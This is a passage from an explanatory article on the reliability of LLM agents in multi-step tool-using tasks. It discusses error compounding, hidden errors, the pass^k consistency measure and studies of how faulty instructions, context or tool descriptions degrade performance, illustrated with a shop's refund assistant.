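Kraishan's agents reported a problem with 26.8 per cent of correct results. If f has that value, detection is 58.8 per cent and r is 0.9, checking does more harm than good once b exceeds about 4 per cent. Even when b is 2 per cent, the success rate for the twenty-call job drops from 83 to 74 per cent. The threshold is so low because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The assistant can therefore tolerate more false alarms on lookups, which it can safely repeat, than on payments.

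### Where independence fails

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the exact chance that the whole task succeeds only if each rate is the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Using each step's average success rate instead can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

If errors tend to fall in the same runs, multiplying the step success rates underestimates how often the whole job succeeds. Suppose 2 per cent of twenty-step jobs confuse the assistant so badly that it gets every step wrong, and it handles the rest perfectly. Each step is then right 98 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of jobs succeed. At the other extreme, if no run contains more than one error, only 60 per cent of jobs succeed. A step success rate of 98 per cent can therefore produce a job success rate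 anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent.

The product overestimates success on the whole task when the per-step success rate comes from short tests and later steps are harder. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

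To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy was lower after a long history even when every earlier answer was right, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of past errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue text the way it began, so they make more mistakes when the history is full of them.

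Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, removing the earlier turns from the context also helped, but asking the model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. The shop can start a fresh session for each of the six refunds so that the assistant never sees its mistakes from earlier ones.

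Keeping track of progress is a separate weak point. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that extra blocks of text in the context damaged a counter the model updated at every step far more than they damaged its work on each item. The harness, rather than the model, should therefore record which buyers have received their money.

Long chains of calls can work if the individual steps are reliable enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the ones before. If each step succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling the basic operations several times and comparing the answers. This works for MD5 because each operation has one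 right answer, but it would help less with an ambiguous input, such as a customer's request for "a dozen or so".

#### Errors that stay hidden

The formulas so far treat a run as either right or wrong, but a run can also contain an error that hasn't yet made it fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run may become contaminated, and a contaminated run may recover, fail or stay contaminated.

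Suppose that at each step 3 per cent of clean runs pick up an error and 5 per cent of contaminated runs fail (illustrative values from the paper). If half of the contaminated runs recover at each step, then after twenty steps about 90 per cent of runs are clean, 5 per cent have failed and 5 per cent carry an error. If only one in twenty recovers at each step, 66 per cent are clean, 14 per cent have failed and 20 per cent carry an undetected error. An operator who counted only the failures would put the second system's success rate at 86 per cent.

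The paper reviews evidence that the chance of an error rises after a first mistake, and that agents rarely catch their own mistakes. It also notes that most of this evidence is observational. Hard tasks cause both first mistakes and later ones, so a run of errors doesn't prove that the first caused the rest. An experiment can avoid this problem by inserting the first mistake deliberately.

### Recovering from a wrong call

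Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, ran that experiment with tool calls. They took records of agents working on tasks from ToolBench, a collection of real online tools, cut each record off partway through and added one wrong call at the end. The agent then had to continue as if it had made the call itself. The wrong calls were of four types: the wrong tool, an empty argument, a wrong argument name or a wrong value. The test used 200 cases and nine models. The table shows how many points the completion rate fell for some of the models.

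| Model | Wrong tool | Empty argument | Wrong value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14.4 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.9 | 9.2 | 10.6 |

None of these errors hurt GPT-4o much, so one bad call in the history doesn't have to ruin a task. The open models were hurt more, and a wrong value was the hardest error for them to overcome. The larger Qwen model recovered almost completely from a wrong tool or an empty argument, but it did hardly any better than the small one when the error was a wrong value.

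Xiong, Wang and colleagues attribute this to size improving a model's ability to follow instructions more than its ability to reason. A simpler possibility is that the larger model is just better at responding to error messages. A call with an empty argument usually produces an error message, while a call with a wrong value often returns a plausible answer to a different question. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the type of error and how visible it was changed together.

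The paper also overstates some of its results. It reports that argument errors cut success by more than 12 points in most cases, but its table shows a loss that large in only about a third. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured losses are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still easy to reuse. The shop can save a correct run of the glaze job, insert a refund calculated for 10 mugs instead of 12, and see whether the assistant corrects the amount before it files the summary.

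### Succeeding every time

An average success rate leaves out something the shop needs to know, which is whether the assistant fails occasionally on every kind of request or constantly on a few. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates the two. It is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

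(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs).

With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62 per cent.

Two hypothetical assistants both succeed 80 per cent of the time on average. The first has an 80 per cent chance on every task. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60 per cent chance on the other half.

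| | Average success (%) | pass^8 |
|---|---:|---|
| Failures spread evenly | 80 | 0.8⁸ = 17% |
| Failures in half of the tasks | 80 | (1 + 0.6⁸) / 2 = 51% |

The second assistant's failures are easier to manage, because the first could fail on any request. If the shop can identify the difficult half of the requests, it can send those to an employee and leave the rest to the second assistant.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both assistants would score above 99 per cent on it at k = 8. It suits writing programs, where tests can pick out an attempt that works, but not issuing refunds, where the shop can't make eight attempts and keep the best one.

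Yao and colleagues applied pass^k to customer-service tasks. One language model played a customer, and the agent under test used tools to change a shop's or an airline's records. A program then compared the final database state with the correct one and checked whether the agent had given the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent.

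The agent was erratic, as that result is usually quoted to show, but its failures were unevenly spread across tasks. An even spread would have given a pass^8 of about 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so most of the consistent successes must have come from a group of tasks that were easy for the agent. The agent also ran at its least random setting while the simulated customer varied its wording, so much of the inconsistency was probably a response to different phrasings of the same request.

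GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. It used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier check had found mistakes in the other 24. It scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two assistants above, the evenly unreliable one would score 0.36 and the other 0.52.

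Consistency remained low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing and files. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about the whole industry. For a shop, the more useful finding may be that wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common violation in the customer-service tasks.

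Some failures recur on every attempt, and retrying the task costs money and changes little. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In the group labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent got all three right on 11 per cent of tasks.

Pass^k is an average over tasks, so it can hide changes in individual tasks. An update that fixed currency conversion but broke partial refunds, for example, could leave the shop's pass^8 unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task to see which tasks became more or less reliable after a change.

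### Long tasks with faulty information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested how faulty information affects long tasks. It altered one of four things the agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool listing. Each change removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of change.

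The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long jobs in realistic software, and each run either succeeds or fails. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once in the original form and once with each kind of change, so every model made 300 altered runs per benchmark. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that each altered task had the same goal and could still be solved. The agent could ask the user for missing information that was not available anywhere else.

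| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Loss (%) | Toolathlon, original → altered | Loss (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1 |
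| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1 |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8 | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4 |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents but also the largest drop, so a developer who chose a model by its original score would have picked the most fragile one.

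The consistent direction of the results is more trustworthy than the individual rows or the ranking of the models. A Toolathlon score of 12 means that Qwen3.8-Max completed three tasks out of 25, and its loss of 40.8 per cent is relative to those three. Each model attempted each original task only once, so one lucky or unlucky run moves its starting score by four points. The 25 Toolathlon tasks were those, out of the benchmark's 79, for which the full set of runs finished within the researchers' computing budget, so the selection was not random and may have favoured shorter tasks.

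More capable models tended to lose less. The three that score highest on a general index of ability, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. But the link was weak, and with ten models it could be chance. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents. A model's rank on one benchmark barely predicted its rank on the other.

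For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, the most harmful change differed between the two. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedures hurt the models most, but several other kinds of change were almost as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful change, so the loss there partly measures whether agents stop to ask a question.

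#### Extra cost and missing awareness

Faulty information can make an agent use more tokens even when it completes the task. Xu and colleagues measured this only for Hunyuan-3-High. Its successful runs used 73 per cent more tokens on average, and it completed 44 per cent fewer tasks per million tokens. Median token use hardly changed, because most runs were normal and only a few kept repeating steps. A limit on the number of calls per task would contain the extra token use better than a larger token budget for every task.

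The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27 of them, the model never suggested that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem, concluded it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. It never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools were at fault. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

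In one example from the study, an agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The buyer's shares traded at 17.1 times earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times the target's earnings of $466 million, so the answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a presentation that the agent could open. The agent searched the presentation only for the earnings figure, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

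These 30 runs cover 13 tasks and one model, chosen because its score had dropped the most. Only ten come from APEX-Agents, where the score fell from 88 to 47 over 300 altered runs. That is surprisingly few, so they may not be typical of the rest. The researchers read only failed runs, which excludes any run where the agent noticed the fault and fixed it, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often noticing a problem led to success.

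### Which faults do the most damage

Three studies that rank faults in tools and tool listings reach three different answers.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful fault | Damaged tool results | A similar, unneeded tool | A false tool description |
| Success or loss | 46% success, against 92% with an altered listing | 4.7 points lost, against 1.3 for outdated descriptions | 21.1 points lost, against 4.3 for an added fake tool |
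| Task | One call | One call | Long jobs |
| Model | Seven models | Qwen3.5-9B | Hunyuan-3-High |
| Did the test damage tool results? | Yes | No | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers altered. Only ToolRobustBench, the test by Zheng and colleagues, damaged the results that tools return, so the other two studies don't show whether damaged results are worse than a bad listing. The changes to descriptions also differed. The outdated descriptions in the drift study were still right about what each tool did, but one description in AgentPerturb falsely stated that a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. An agent that relies on this description will avoid a tool it needs, so it will never get an error message that could correct the mistake.

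Missing descriptions do less harm than false ones. When Xiong, Wang and colleagues removed all tool documentation, GPT-4o's completion rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.4 per cent, and the larger Qwen2.5 model's from 62.0 to 56.9. A model can often guess what a tool does from its name, but a false description overrides that guess.

Task length explains part of the difference in findings about unneeded tools. A model that chooses the wrong tool in a single-call test has no second attempt, whereas an agent that calls a fake tool during a long task gets an error and can try something else. The agent also already has many tools to choose from, while the drift study's tasks began with only one.

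Model size probably matters too, since interface drift did much less harm to GPT-4o-mini than to the small Qwen model. A stronger model may ignore an irrelevant tool but still rely on a false description, because nothing in the description shows that it is false.

The AgentPerturb ranking is also the least certain of the three. It is based on 19 tasks with a rewritten description and 23 with a fake tool, so the losses amount to about four tasks versus one. A gap of that size could be due to chance.

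The shop's first tests should therefore depend on the job. For a single refund, the shop should focus on damaged results, such as a stale exchange rate. If it uses a small model, it should retest whenever it adds a tool that resembles an existing one. For the glaze job, its tests should include an outdated refund policy and a request that leaves out the batch number, because on long tasks, faulty procedures and requests did more harm than most changes to the tools.
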